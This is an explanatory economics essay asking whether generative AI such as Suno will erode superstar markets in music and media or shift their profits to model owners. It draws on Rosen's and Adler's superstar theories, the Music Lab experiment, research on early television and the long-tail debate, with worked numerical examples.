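# Will generative AI end superstar markets or move their profits to the owners of AI models?

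## The question and the economic terms it uses

In a superstar market, small differences in appeal produce very large differences in income, so a few sellers earn most of the money. Recorded music, books and film are the usual examples. These markets depend heavily on joint consumption, meaning that one performance or file can serve any number of people at almost no extra cost, so millions of people can all pick the same favourite. Generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, could make works that fit one person's taste so well that fewer people want the hits. It could also move the money that people spend on culture to the companies that own the models. Either change could happen without the other.

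### Two monthly payments

An individual US plan for Spotify, a music-streaming service, cost $12.99 a month on 30 November 2026 (Boles, 2026, *Spotify Premium price by country in 2026*). According to Spotify's guide for artists, the company pays roughly two-thirds of its music revenue to rights holders, the owners of copyrights, who are often record labels or publishers rather than artists. About four-fifths of that share goes to the owners of recordings and one-fifth to the owners of compositions. Ignoring taxes, the $12.99 fee therefore splits into about $6.93 for recordings, $1.73 for compositions and $4.33 for Spotify. A 2024 estimate by the consultancy MIDiA Research, which appears in Relix's *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report* (2026), is similar, with 56% for recordings, 14% for compositions and 30% for the service.

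Spotify divides royalties by each artist's share of all streams, a rule called a pro-rata pool, so her fee does not follow her own listening. If she plays only one obscure folk singer all month, most of her money still goes to the rights holders of the artists everyone else played. Some artists' groups want user-centric payment instead, which divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played. Under that rule, as ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* explains, the folk singer's rights holders would receive the whole two-thirds. The singer's own share depends on a contract. A traditional label usually keeps the larger part, while artists who pay a distributor can keep nearly everything.

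The same listener now also pays for Suno, a company whose model turns a typed description into a finished song. Its basic paid plan costs $10 a month, or $8 for people who pay by the year. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno* reports that the company had 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue as of February 2026. That is about $12.50 per subscriber per month, nearly the price of Spotify. In spring 2026, the $8 plan included up to 500 new songs a month, or as little as 1.6 cents a song.

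The second payment is harder to trace. Suno shares revenue with the rights holders that have signed licences, but its chief product officer, Jack Brody, would not disclose the terms to Axios for *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Warner Music's chief executive told his staff that the label's artists and songwriters would share in the subscription money, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Universal and Sony have not signed licences and are suing. Another part of the fee pays for computing. Robinson's Billboard report, *AI music startup Suno has spent $32M on compute power*, describes investment documents that put training spending since January 2024 at $32 million for computing and $2,000 for data. Those figures predate the licensed models, and spending on data must have grown since.

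### Cost, rent and surplus

A fixed cost stays the same however many customers a seller has. A marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer. If an album costs $100,000 to record, that is $100 per listener with a thousand listeners and ten cents per listener with a million, while the marginal cost of one more stream is close to nothing. A song generator has a similar cost structure. Sacra, an investment research firm, describes Suno's rival Udio as a business with large fixed costs for research, computing and lawyers and minimal marginal costs per song. The marginal cost is still above zero because every new song takes fresh computation, whereas a finished recording only has to be copied.

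Suppose a company spends $48 million to train a song model that will sell for one year before something better replaces it. Each subscriber pays $10 a month and uses $2 of computing, which leaves $8 a month, or $96 a year, above marginal cost. With 500,000 subscribers, this amount comes to exactly $48 million. It only repays the money spent on training, although it looks like profit in the year's accounts. Economists call this income a quasi-rent. Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward, in a 1987 passage quoted in antidismal's *Alfred Marshall and hold-up* (2009), define it as the excess over what keeps a resource in service, and call it "a recovery of sunk costs". With 750,000 subscribers, the amount above marginal cost rises to $72 million. The extra $24 million is rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a seller supplying.

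If a tax or a rival took away the $24 million of rent, the company would still have reason to train its next model. If a price war pushed the fee down to $3, the company would keep selling its existing model, since $3 still covers the $2 of computing, but it would have no reason to train another. Rent also depends on risk. If only half of such models ever find customers, a successful one has to earn $96 million to justify the risk, so the company's $72 million includes no rent. The same reasoning applies to people. A singer who earns $5 million a year and would otherwise teach for $50,000 has a rent of $4.95 million, less whatever part repays years of unpaid practice and the label's spending on other singers who failed.

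Buyers gain too. Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) observes that people usually pay less for a thing than they would pay rather than go without it. The difference is consumer surplus. If the listener would pay up to $20 a month for Spotify and pays $12.99, her surplus is $7.01. If the song generator is worth $15 to her and costs $10, her surplus is $5. If competition cut the generator's price to $3, her surplus would rise to $12, and the owner would lose the $7 she gained. But a second person, who values the generator at only $6, would now buy it too, and that sale would create new value. Industry revenue can therefore fall steeply while the public is better off. Doug Shapiro, a media analyst and former Time Warner executive, counts both profit and consumer surplus as value in *Infinite Content* (2026).

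### Two kinds of AI work, and two kinds of company

A mass-sold AI work is a book, image or song made with AI and offered to many buyers. It appears in the same shops and playlists as human work and benefits from joint consumption in the same way. If a $1 million royalty pool covers 100 million streams, each stream earns one cent. If AI tracks add 25 million streams but no new subscribers, each stream earns 0.8 cents. This is market dilution, the fall in earnings per work when many substitutable works enter a market. Spotify gives dilution of the pool as a reason for filtering out mass uploads. A mass-sold AI song can also become a hit, and the superstar market would then continue with AI songs among its hits.

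An individually generated work is one that a model makes for one person, on request or from that person's data. Amy Wu Martin, an investor at Menlo Ventures, makes songs for her son on Suno and speaks of "single-player creation and consumption" (Lazarus 2026, *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*). Suno's users generate 7 million tracks a day. At that rate they produce 100 million tracks, roughly the size of Spotify's catalogue, in about two weeks, so very few of these songs can have an audience of any size. The songs draw nothing directly from a royalty pool, but they reduce the time people spend listening to other music, and if a listener cancels Spotify, rights holders lose the $8.66 they used to receive from her fee. Wu Martin's colleague C.C. Gong says that she has already moved most of her listening to Suno. Since Menlo Ventures has invested in Suno, its partners'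 habits are weak evidence of how other people listen.

The two kinds differ in how the output is used, not in which software made it. Suno's paid plans include commercial rights, so a father who makes a lullaby for his child can later sell it. Some products fall between the two kinds. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie, for example, lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno, which gives each fan a private version of a song that other fans know.

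That case combines two benefits that most works offer in unequal amounts. Match value is what a person gains because a work fits their own taste or situation, and social value is what a person gains because others know the same work or performer. Individually generated works have high match value, but that doesn't determine who keeps the value. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells human creators' works alongside works from its own AI. Each human work suits some buyers better than others, while the AI suits all buyers equally well. Every buyer is therefore willing to pay the same amount for the AI's works, and the platform can charge exactly that amount.

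In an invented example, three listeners value a singer's album at $12, $9 and $7. At a price of $7, the seller earns $21 and the listeners keep $7 of surplus. An AI generator worth $10 to each listener sells at $10, earns $30 and leaves them no surplus. In the model, the platform raises the AI price as quality improves. A rule that makes it share AI revenue with creators raises their income but lowers consumer surplus, because the platform no longer has to protect the creators' own sales to keep their training data, and so charges more for their works. These results assume a single platform whose AI is better than anything buyers can get elsewhere. A second generator of equal quality would prevent the loss to listeners.

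The company that collects such a price is a model owner, meaning any company that owns a generative model, including specialist makers of music or image models. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable general models. Suno is a model owner but not a frontier developer. It trained its v6 models from scratch on licensed music and on data about which songs its users preferred, according to Brody in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Specialists and frontier developers can do business with each other. In 2024 Suno generated the sound with its own model and used OpenAI's ChatGPT for lyrics and titles, according to The Information. They can also become rivals. OpenAI released a music model, Jukebox, in 2020 and has the money to license training data from the big labels, according to SiliconANGLE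 (2025).

### Where the money could end up

Stars may keep the profits. The economist Paul Ormerod takes this view in *The economics of superstars*, where he treats AI as one more challenge for industries that were very unequal long before the internet. He relies on Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory of how joint consumption magnifies small differences in quality, and adds that people like to have seen the same film because it gives them something to talk about. Top artists still do well under streaming. Spotify (2026) reports that 80 artists each generated more than $10 million in royalties on the service in 2025; a decade earlier, the first artist had only just reached that sum.

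Income may also spread across many more creators. In the same figures, the 100,000th-ranked artist generated about $7,300 in 2025, up from $350 in 2015. Much of that rise comes from Spotify's growth, since its total payouts rose about tenfold over a similar decade. But the rise at rank 100,000 was about twentyfold, which suggests that the share of payouts at that rank roughly doubled. Even so, $7,300 is not enough to live on, and the label may take part of it.

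Platforms and rights holders are well placed to take the money because others have to go through them. Shapiro calls such a position a chokepoint and expects whoever controls one to extract rent. Spotify raised its US prices in 2023, 2024 and 2026, according to TheWrap's *Spotify to Raise Premium Prices Across US Subscription Tiers* (2026). It is now considering charging a further $4 to $5 a month for an AI remix service and is negotiating the licences with the major labels, according to Sharma's *Spotify could make Premium subscribers pay $5 more a month* (2026). KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* reports that remixes would stay inside Spotify, so listeners would pay the same company for both the subscription and the remixes.

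Investors in Suno are betting that profits will go to the owners of AI models. They valued the company at $2.45 billion in November 2025 and at $5.4 billion in June 2026, about 18 times its annual revenue as of February. The June valuation makes sense only if they expect large profits later, and a court order to pay Universal and Sony could take much of those profits.

Competition could instead pass the gains to consumers as low prices. In the theoretical model in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), AI serves the whole low end of the market at marginal cost, and the middle is hollowed out. Several of these outcomes can therefore hold at once in different parts of one market.

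Whether hits lose their audience depends on how people weigh match value against social value. The answer does not determine whether model owners earn rents, which depends mostly on how many comparable models compete, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

| | Model owners charge well above cost | Competition holds prices near cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hits lose their audience | Listeners turn to songs made for them, and one generator is clearly the best. Its owner collects much of what stars and labels used to earn. | Many generators are equally good. Listeners get songs to order for pennies, and neither stars nor model owners earn much. |
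| Hits keep their audience | Fans stay with the same stars but pay for remixes from the one model that holds the licences, or musicians all rent the same indispensable tool. | AI songs are a cheap sideline, and stars earn about what they did before. |

Seth Godin, an American writer on marketing, makes the plainest case for the upper row. In *An end to pop*, a 2023 post on Seth's Blog, he argued that pop culture depends on scarcity. When there were a few television stations and a dozen radio stations, people heard the same things at the same time. He guessed that a popular song fifty years earlier had reached twenty times as many people as a hit did in 2023. He expected AI to add thousands or millions of songs within weeks, a few of them hits. Thousands of people in Nashville or Hollywood would lose the chance to make a fortune with a guitar or a typewriter, and culture would return to small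 circles of people, as it had been a century before.

That forecast was about mass-sold works. In *The infinite tail*, a January 2026 post also on Seth's Blog, Godin wrote about individually generated ones, such as recipes that nobody has cooked, recordings of 1974 Grateful Dead concerts that never took place, and eventually Netflix shows "for an audience of one". He expected most of them to be banal at first and to get better. In both posts, hits survive but matter less. His twentyfold guess, for which he gives no data, is about audiences, not income. A hit can reach a smaller share of the public and still earn more, as Spotify's 80 top artists suggest. Godin did not say who would collect the money, only that the business model was "hard to visualize".

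## Why slightly better performers earn far more

Whether AI breaks up superstar markets depends on what creates them. Sherwin Rosen's 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars* set out to explain why performers' earnings differ so much more than their talents do. Rosen's answer is that many people can enjoy the same performance, which economists call joint consumption, and that listening takes time.

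### Rosen's model

Suppose that talent has a number, z, and that a performance of talent z gives each listener z units of quality. Listeners care about the total, so two performances of talent 5 please them as much as one of talent 10, but take twice as long. Each performance costs a listener a price, p, plus time worth s. Competition sets a full price for each unit of quality, v, which covers both money and time. A listener will therefore give up vz for a performance. Since s of that is time, the performer can charge the rest:

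p = vz − s

Let v be $2 and s be $10. A singer with a talent of 10 can charge $20 − $10 = $10, and a singer with a talent of 11 can charge $22 − $10 = $12. The better singer is 10% more talented but can charge 20% more, because an hour of listening to either singer takes the same amount of the listener's time, so the same $10 is subtracted for both.

Audience size widens the gap further. Serving m listeners costs k·m²/2, where k measures how quickly costs grow as a performer books larger halls and travels further. One more listener adds km to the cost, so a performer gains from a bigger audience until km equals the price per listener, p. The most profitable audience size is therefore m = p/k, which brings in revenue of p²/k, half of which covers costs. If k is one cent, the weaker singer charges $10, draws 1,000 listeners and takes in $10,000, while the better one charges $12, draws 1,200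 and takes in $14,400. A 10% lead in talent therefore produces a 44% lead in revenue.

If recording makes it much cheaper to serve a large audience, k falls. Both singers can then supply far more music, and the extra supply pushes down v.

| | Concert halls | Recordings | Cheaper recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost factor k | $0.01 | $0.0001 | $0.00004 |
| Full price of a unit of quality, v | $2.00 | $1.05 | $1.00 |
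| Talent 10: price | $10.00 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Talent 10: audience | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Talent 10: revenue | $10,000 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Talent 11: price | $12.00 | $1.55 | $1.00 |
| Talent 11: audience | 1,200 | 15,500 | 25,000 |
| Talent 11: revenue | $14,400 | $24,025 | $25,000 |

When v reaches $1, the weaker singer has to leave the market. Her recording provides 10 units of quality and takes $10 worth of the listener's time, so even if it is free, the listener gives up $1 a unit. The better singer's recording provides 11 units for the same $10 of time plus a $1 price, which is also $1 a unit. The weaker singer can match that offer only by giving her work away. For the same reason, free music that is only a little worse can fail to win listeners, whether a person or a machine made it.

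The two singers together earned $24,400 in the concert halls. The star, now alone in the market, earns $25,000, so nearly all of her gain came from her rival. Listeners now pay half as much for each unit of quality. The example assumes strong demand, since listeners end up buying about twelve times as much quality as at the start. If they wanted less, v would fall further and the star could lose income too.

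### What the model leaves out

Rosen assumed that mediocre performances are poor replacements for an excellent one. In a passage that Schulze quotes in *Superstars*, he wrote that a succession of mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". His model captures this with the time cost s. Schulze adds that the model predicts too few stars. Several live performers can survive because a concert is more enjoyable in a medium-sized hall than in a football stadium, but recordings have no such limit, so the model predicts that the best artist will serve everyone. Yet there are far more than two or three film stars of each sex, because tastes differ and people like variety.

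Lex Borghans and Loek Groot argued in 1998 that better talent and free copying do not by themselves make anyone rich. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, illustrates this with two listeners who would each pay up to $1 for artist A and $2 for artist B. Without copying, each artist serves one listener, so A earns $1 and B earns $2. With free copying, B could serve both. But if she charges $1.50, each listener gains 50 cents, and A can win both by charging 25 cents, which gives each a gain of 75 cents. B has to lower her price to $1 to keep both listeners, so she still earns $2.

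A star can therefore charge no more than the value of her lead over the nearest rival. If copying costs nothing and a rival with a talent of 10 gives recordings away, the singer with a talent of 11 can charge at most $1. If the rival's talent is 10.99, she can charge only about one cent. Rosen's model implies that a star should have a huge audience but a modest income if many artists are nearly as good as she is.

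### Stars who are no better than their rivals

In 1985 the economist Moshe Adler offered a different explanation. In his theory, many artists have enough talent to be stars, and audiences gather around a few of them because people enjoy art more when they know more about it. Economists call this knowledge consumption capital. Fans build it by listening to an artist, talking with others who know the artist, and reading press coverage. Conversation and press coverage are easier to find when the artist is popular, so each listener does better by choosing an artist others have chosen.

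Such a market can produce a star by luck. At first, listeners pick among equally good artists at random, and one artist happens to get a few more fans. This makes her slightly more rewarding to follow, so others switch to her and her lead grows. An equally talented newcomer cannot win the audience back even with a lower price, because the newcomer's fans would have nobody to talk to. A close rival therefore does not limit the star's price, as it does in the example of artists A and B. The role of luck is also hard to see, because listeners usually think an artist they have followed for years is better than one they have just heard.

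Artists don't leave the first step to chance. Adler notes that some authors buy copies of their own books to reach the bestseller list, some musicians pay disc jockeys, and artists appear on talk shows. Borghans and Groot objected that rivals would spend so much on promotion that the eventual star would gain little. Adler replied that each of many equal candidates has a small chance of winning and so spends little. Suppose that 100 equally gifted singers compete for a career worth $1 million. Each has an expected gain of $10,000 and will spend at most that much on promotion, so the winner keeps at least $990,000. But the singers as a group may spend the entire $1 million, so both sides have a point.

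Early attempts to decide between the two theories ran into the difficulty of measuring talent. William Hamlen compared the record sales of 115 singers from 1955 to 1987 with the harmonic richness of their voices. Singers with better voices sold more, but sales rose much less than in proportion to voice quality, whereas Rosen's theory predicts that they rise more than in proportion. Schulze doubts that harmonic richness measures talent in popular music, and cites Bob Dylan, whose fame does not rest on a harmonious voice. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox found that, among performers with at least one gold record between 1958 and 1989, about half had one, a sixth had two and a twelfth had three. The same pattern would arise without any differences in talent if buyers tended to pick whatever earlier buyers picked. Schulze objects that it might also arise if buyers shared a liking for quality and had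 some taste for variety.

Luck is easier to isolate in the Queen Elizabeth piano competition, which Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied. The organisers assign the order of performance at random, yet the order affects how the judges rank the pianists. A high rank brings more success afterwards, so some pianists owe part of their success to luck.

### The Music Lab experiment

A real market runs only once, so nobody can see whether a hit would become one again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market many times in parallel. They put 48 songs by obscure bands on a website where visitors could listen to songs, rate them from one to five stars and download them free. A student-radio DJ and a music editor who checked the list beforehand recognised none of the bands. The 14,341 participants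 came mostly from Bolt, a site popular with American teenagers.

About a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality. The computer randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero. In the first of two experiments, each of the 7,149 participants saw the songs in a random order. In the second, with 7,192 people, the page listed the songs from most to least downloaded.

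In both experiments, downloads were more unequally distributed in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and inequality was greater in the second experiment than in the first. It was also harder to predict which songs would win, because a song's share of downloads differed more from one world to another than between random halves of the independent group. Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The counts changed which songs people chose, but people downloaded about as many songs whether or not they could see them (1.2 against 1.1 each in the first experiment, and 1.4 against 1.5 in the second).

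The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence than the comparison within each. A ranked list puts popular songs where visitors look first, so some of the extra inequality may come from position on the page. Women and girls also made up 36% of participants in the first experiment and 74% in the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. They expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and far more songs.

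The experiment supports Adler's claim that a chance lead can grow, but it does not test his reason for it, because participants could not discuss the songs with one another. Some may have used the counts only as a quick way to find something good. This matters for AI because software that knows a listener's taste could replace download counts as a guide to quality, but it could not provide her with friends who know the same song.

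### Television and the pay of entertainers

Music Lab measured downloads of free songs, so it provides no direct evidence about income. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) provides some by using the arrival of television in the United States to test Rosen's prediction about technology. Early stations had to film most shows live, close to their antennas, so a new station gave local performers a much larger audience. Theatres before television held between 400 and 12,000 people, while a television show in 1949 could reach about 62,000 in the average local market.

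Koenig used census records from 1940 to 1970 for 722 local labour markets and five occupations: actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. He compared changes in pay in places that gained a television station with changes elsewhere. Two events helped him rule out other explanations. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission found an error in its calculations of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years, which left some places without stations they had been about to get. In 1956 the videotape recorder arrived, which let stations show recordings made elsewhere, and filming moved to national centres.

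A local television station raised the share of entertainers in the top 1% of American earners from about 4% to about 8%. The share between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by only about half, and that estimate is too rough to rule out no change. The number of jobs paying between the 25th and 90th percentiles fell, while the number of badly paid jobs grew. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13% where a television signal arrived, though the margin of error runs from almost no fall to a fall of more than a fifth. A station also raised the share of entertainers' income going to the top 10% by about a quarter and the share going to the top 1% by more than half, and it nearly doubled the share going to the top 0.1%.

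Places that missed out on stations because of the licence freeze showed no such changes, and neither did doctors, engineers and managers in the towns that got stations. By 1970, after local filming had ended, the difference between towns had disappeared. Korla Pandit, an organist who performed in a jewelled turban and pretended to be Indian, became a local favourite on the Los Angeles station KTLA. He never became a national star, and by the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at mall openings.

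These results fit Rosen's account of how a larger audience concentrates income, and the shrinking middle matches the weaker singer's losses in the worked example. They are weaker evidence on whether talent or luck determines who wins. Koenig traced performers listed in directories as television stars in 1950 and found that about 60% were already in the best-paid tenth of earners in 1940, so television mostly boosted existing careers. But high pay in 1940 could reflect fame as well as skill, and Adler's theory also predicts that already famous people will gain most from a bigger audience.

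The 99th percentile of local entertainers' wages rose by about 20%, much less than audiences did. One reason is that performers' share of the income from a large audience depends on competition among the companies that reach it. In towns with a single station, the share of entertainers in the top 1% of earners hardly rose. In towns with several stations, it rose by roughly ten percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. Towns where the freeze had kept out a second station looked like the other single-station towns.

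### What superstar incomes need

Koenig expects no superstar effects where individual talent is easy to replace. In an interview for the American Economic Association's summary *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), he gave comedy as an example of talent that is hard to replace, since two mediocre shows are much less rewarding than one good one. Together with Rosen's model and Adler's theory, this gives three conditions for superstar effects.

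1. Joint consumption: even the best plumber can mend only one sink at a time, so plumbing has no superstars. A trained AI model, by contrast, comes close to meeting this condition itself.
2. Poor substitutes: buyers must be unwilling to accept several lesser works, or a cheap one that is nearly as good, in place of the star's. The time that each work takes makes them choosier, but a crowd of almost equal rivals pushes the star's price down.
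3. Value in shared knowledge, or social value: a star who is clearly better than everyone else can earn a great deal without it. A star with many equally gifted rivals cannot, because nothing else would stop listeners from moving to a cheaper one.

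## Why cheap distribution favours both niche works and hits

Rosen's theory implies that cheap copying strengthens stars, because one recording can serve everyone. Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired magazine, expected digital technology to weaken their dominance. In Wired's *The Long Tail* (2004), which he expanded into a book in 2006, he argued that many hits dominate because shops, cinemas and radio stations have room for only a few works. He thought people who could choose from everything would find that their tastes were less mainstream than they had believed. The title refers to a chart that ranks works by sales, with a few tall bars on the left and a very long run of tiny ones on the right.

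### Anderson's three causes

The argument rests on cheap production, unlimited stock and easier search. When production is cheap, more works are made. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2016) reports that the number of new music releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, even though the industry's revenue was falling steeply.

Unlimited stock lets niche works stay on sale. In 2004 a cinema needed about 1,500 viewers over two weeks to cover the rent of a screen, and a record shop had to sell two copies of a CD each year to justify its half inch of shelf. Those customers also had to live nearby. Suppose a documentary would appeal to half a million Americans, or about one in 600. A cinema in a town of 100,000 people can expect about 170 of them, so it won't show the film, but a website can serve the whole half million.

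Easier search lets people find niche works. Anderson's main example is *Touching the Void*, Joe Simpson's 1988 book about a near-fatal climb in Peru, which was almost out of print a decade later. Then Jon Krakauer's *Into Thin Air*, about another mountaineering tragedy, became a bestseller, and Amazon's software began recommending Simpson's book to Krakauer's readers. By 2004 it was outselling *Into Thin Air* by more than two to one. The recommendations helped turn a niche book into a hit, but a new edition, shop displays and a film also helped, so Amazon's share of the credit is uncertain.

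Anderson's interest began with an online jukebox that offered 10,000 albums. According to eWeek, he guessed that customers would play at least one track from half of the albums in a quarter, but the figure was 98%. One play in three months is a low threshold, however. According to *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (Elberse, 2008), Anderson's book makes a much bolder forecast, that combined sales of works too obscure for ordinary shops would exceed sales of the works those shops carry.

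Even if that happened, few makers of obscure works would earn much. In *Increasing returns to information in digital music downloads*, Duch-Brown and Martens (2013) examined 7.6 billion downloads in 18 countries from 2006 to 2011 and found that the median song sold two copies a year. At 99 cents each, such a song brings in $1.98 a year, but a shop with a million of them takes in nearly $2 million before it pays the rights holders. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, Anderson also expected opportunities for companies that gather niche works or help customers find them, as well as for the suppliers.

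### Causes that help hits

Technology is only one influence on how sales divide between hits and niche works. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2010), in *Long Tails vs. Superstars*, classify the causes of both effects as technological or non-technological. With the causes that Anderson, Rosen, Adler and Elberse describe, the classification looks like this:

| | Causes that lengthen the tail | Causes that strengthen hits |
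|---|---|---|
| Technological | Cheap recording and publishing; unlimited stock; samples and recommendations that match works to tastes | Free copying; bestseller lists; recommendations that follow popularity |
| Non-technological | Differences in taste; heavy users who want more than the hits | The pleasure of knowing what others know; marketing budgets that favour a few titles; light users who try only famous works |

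Marketing can matter as much as copying. In 2006 the American publisher Grand Central spent $7 million on its most heavily promoted book and made a gross profit of nearly $5 million, about 50 times the average for the 61 hardcovers on its list. Elberse notes that publishers began promoting some books much more heavily than others when shelf space was scarce, but they still have reason to do so when shelf space is unlimited, because readers' attention remains scarce.

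The sociologist William McPhee argued in 1963 that popular works attract most of a field's light users, the people with only a slight interest in it. Elberse found the same pattern at Quickflix, an Australian service that rented DVDs by post. Customers who rented at least one title from the most popular tenth of the catalogue took an average of 20 DVDs in six months, while those who rented from the least popular tenth took an average of 50. Niche titles therefore depend heavily on people who have already seen many of the hits, and a service cannot easily turn light users into heavy ones by adding titles.

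Anderson expected hits to survive. As Reason's *The Long Tail Wags the Culture Market Dog* explains, he thought that services need them to attract customers, whom they can then guide towards lesser-known works. Amazon sold the seventh Harry Potter book for $17.99, against a suggested price of $34.99, partly to encourage other purchases.

### How easier search changes demand

Search appears on both sides of the table because it can change demand in two ways. In *Search Costs, Information Exchange and Sales Concentration in the Digital Music Industry*, Duch-Brown and Martens (2014) studied downloads in 17 countries and found that popular channels such as Facebook and iTunes shifted demand towards superstars, so more people wanted their songs at a given price. The same channels also rotated demand, meaning that people's valuations of a song spread further apart, which helped niche songs.

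Suppose a download costs 99 cents and 100 people guess that an obscure song is worth 80 cents to them. Nobody buys it. Then a free sample shows ten of them that the song is worth $3.50 to them and the other 90 that it is worth 50 cents. The average is still 80 cents, but the song now has ten buyers. A sample has the opposite effect on a popular song. If all 100 people expect the song to be worth $1.20, they all buy it. If a sample leads 80 of them to value it at $1.40 and 20 at 40 cents, it loses 20 buyers. But Facebook may bring the popular song to a second group of 100 people, and if they have the same tastes, its buyers rise to 160. The obscure song doesn't gain buyers this way, because few people know it well enough to post about it.

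Sellers adapt too. Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat (2012), in *Search, Design, and Market Structure*, model a market in which each seller has a fixed quality but chooses a price and a design. Designs range from products that offend nobody to quirky ones that buyers either love or hate. Inspecting each product takes buyers a little effort, and they stop when they find one good enough.

In this model every seller chooses either a design with the broadest appeal or one aimed at a niche. A high-quality seller can win most visitors, so a quirky design would drive some of them away. A low-quality seller would lose most visitors anyway, so she does better by delighting a few and charging them more. When search becomes easier, buyers become pickier, and sellers of middling quality can no longer rely on inoffensive products. Some of them move to niches, where they sell less at a higher margin. Their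 former buyers go partly to the stars and partly to other niche sellers, so both ends of the market can grow at the expense of the middle. This requires a wide choice of designs and fairly small differences in quality. If quality varies a great deal and designs hardly at all, easier search helps only the best sellers.

Cultural works come in a very wide range of designs, and the download data fit the model's prediction. Duch-Brown and Martens found that downloads of songs near the top and bottom of the rankings grew faster than downloads of those in the middle. Jeff Bewkes, then head of Time Warner, had described the same pattern to The Economist in 2009. He said audiences were gathering around blockbusters and splitting into niches, while ignoring works that people used to watch "largely because there was little else on".

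### More entry, more failures and more stars

Cheap production can also create hits, because nobody knows in advance which works will succeed. Aguiar and Waldfogel represent a record label's forecast of an album's revenue as

y′ = y + ν,

where y is what the album would really earn and ν is the error in the forecast. The label releases the album if y′ is higher than the cost of making and releasing it.

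Suppose that this cost falls from $100,000 to $20,000, and labels release 1,000 more albums, each with a forecast of $30,000. If forecasts were perfect, each new album would earn $30,000, less than any album that labels were already releasing. Suppose instead that 900 of them earn $5,000 each, 90 earn $100,000 and ten earn $1.65 million, which still averages $30,000. The lower cost has then led labels to release 900 albums that lose money and ten hits that they would not have released at the old cost.

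Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated what this is worth to listeners using 2011 sales of individual tracks. They predicted each American song's appeal from facts such as its genre, its label and the artist's earlier sales, then calculated what listeners would lose if two-thirds of the new songs had never existed. Removing the songs that actually sold least causes only a small loss, because close substitutes remain. Removing the songs with the worst forecasts reduces consumer surplus by nearly 20 times as much, because some of them were surprise hits.

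That ratio depends on how badly labels predict success. An executive who has heard a song may predict its success better than a formula based on past sales and genre, in which case the true ratio is lower. But other evidence suggests that executives often guess wrong. The major labels can usually sign the most promising artists, yet Aguiar and Waldfogel report that independent labels release a growing share of the bestselling music. Similarly, the technology law blog TechnoLlama cited Amazon data in 2015 showing that independent publishers had produced at least a quarter of the top 100 Kindle e-books.

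Elberse's sales data from 2005 to 2007 suggest the opposite. In a sample of 3,300 musical artists, those on independent labels gained share among niche titles but lost share among more popular titles to major-label stars. Aguiar and Waldfogel describe a longer period, so both findings may be right. In either case, surprise hits replace some of the stars without making the market more equal.

### The Rhapsody dispute

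Rhapsody was an online music service that charged a fixed monthly fee, and Anderson often cited it as an example of the long tail. Elberse examined three months of its records from 2006, in which more than 60,000 subscribers played 32 million tracks from a catalogue of just over a million. The top 10% of tracks received 78% of the plays, and the top 1% received 32%. On average, each track in the top 1% was played about 980 times, and each track in the bottom 90% fewer than eight times. Elberse concluded that hits still dominated and that media companies should keep backing blockbusters.

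*Has “The Long Tail” been refuted?*, a 2008 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Anderson's reply. He pointed out, as Elberse had, that 1% of a million tracks is still 10,000, as many as a typical Wal-Mart stocked. By that count, 68% of plays went to music that a Wal-Mart had no room to stock.

However, the result depends on which shop is used for comparison. Elberse estimates that even the largest music shops stock about 15,000 albums. At ten tracks each, that is 150,000 tracks, more than the top 10% of Rhapsody's catalogue. If those shops stocked the most-played music, less than 22% of plays went to music they didn't carry. The long tail was therefore much smaller for someone who lived near one of these shops than for someone who lived near a Wal-Mart.

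Anderson and Elberse also measured concentration differently. One measure is the share of sales that goes to a fixed number of works, such as the 100 most popular songs. The other is the share that goes to a fixed percentage of works, such as the top 1%, which includes more works as the catalogue grows. If a shop that sells 10,000 songs moves online and offers a million, its top 1% grows from 100 songs to 10,000.

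| | Shop | Online, if customers ignore the new songs | Online, if customers play the new songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs on offer | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of the 100 most popular songs | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Number of songs in the top 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the top 1% | 40% | 100% | 70% |

If customers ignore the new songs, the share of the top 1% jumps from 40% to 100%, although nobody has changed what they play. If customers explore the new songs, the top 100 lose more than a third of their share while the top 1% gains. The share of the top 100 is a better guide to the income of the biggest stars, and the share of the top 1% is a better guide to a newcomer's chances of joining the successful few. A flood of AI-made songs that nobody plays would raise the share of the top 1% without leaving listeners or stars worse off.

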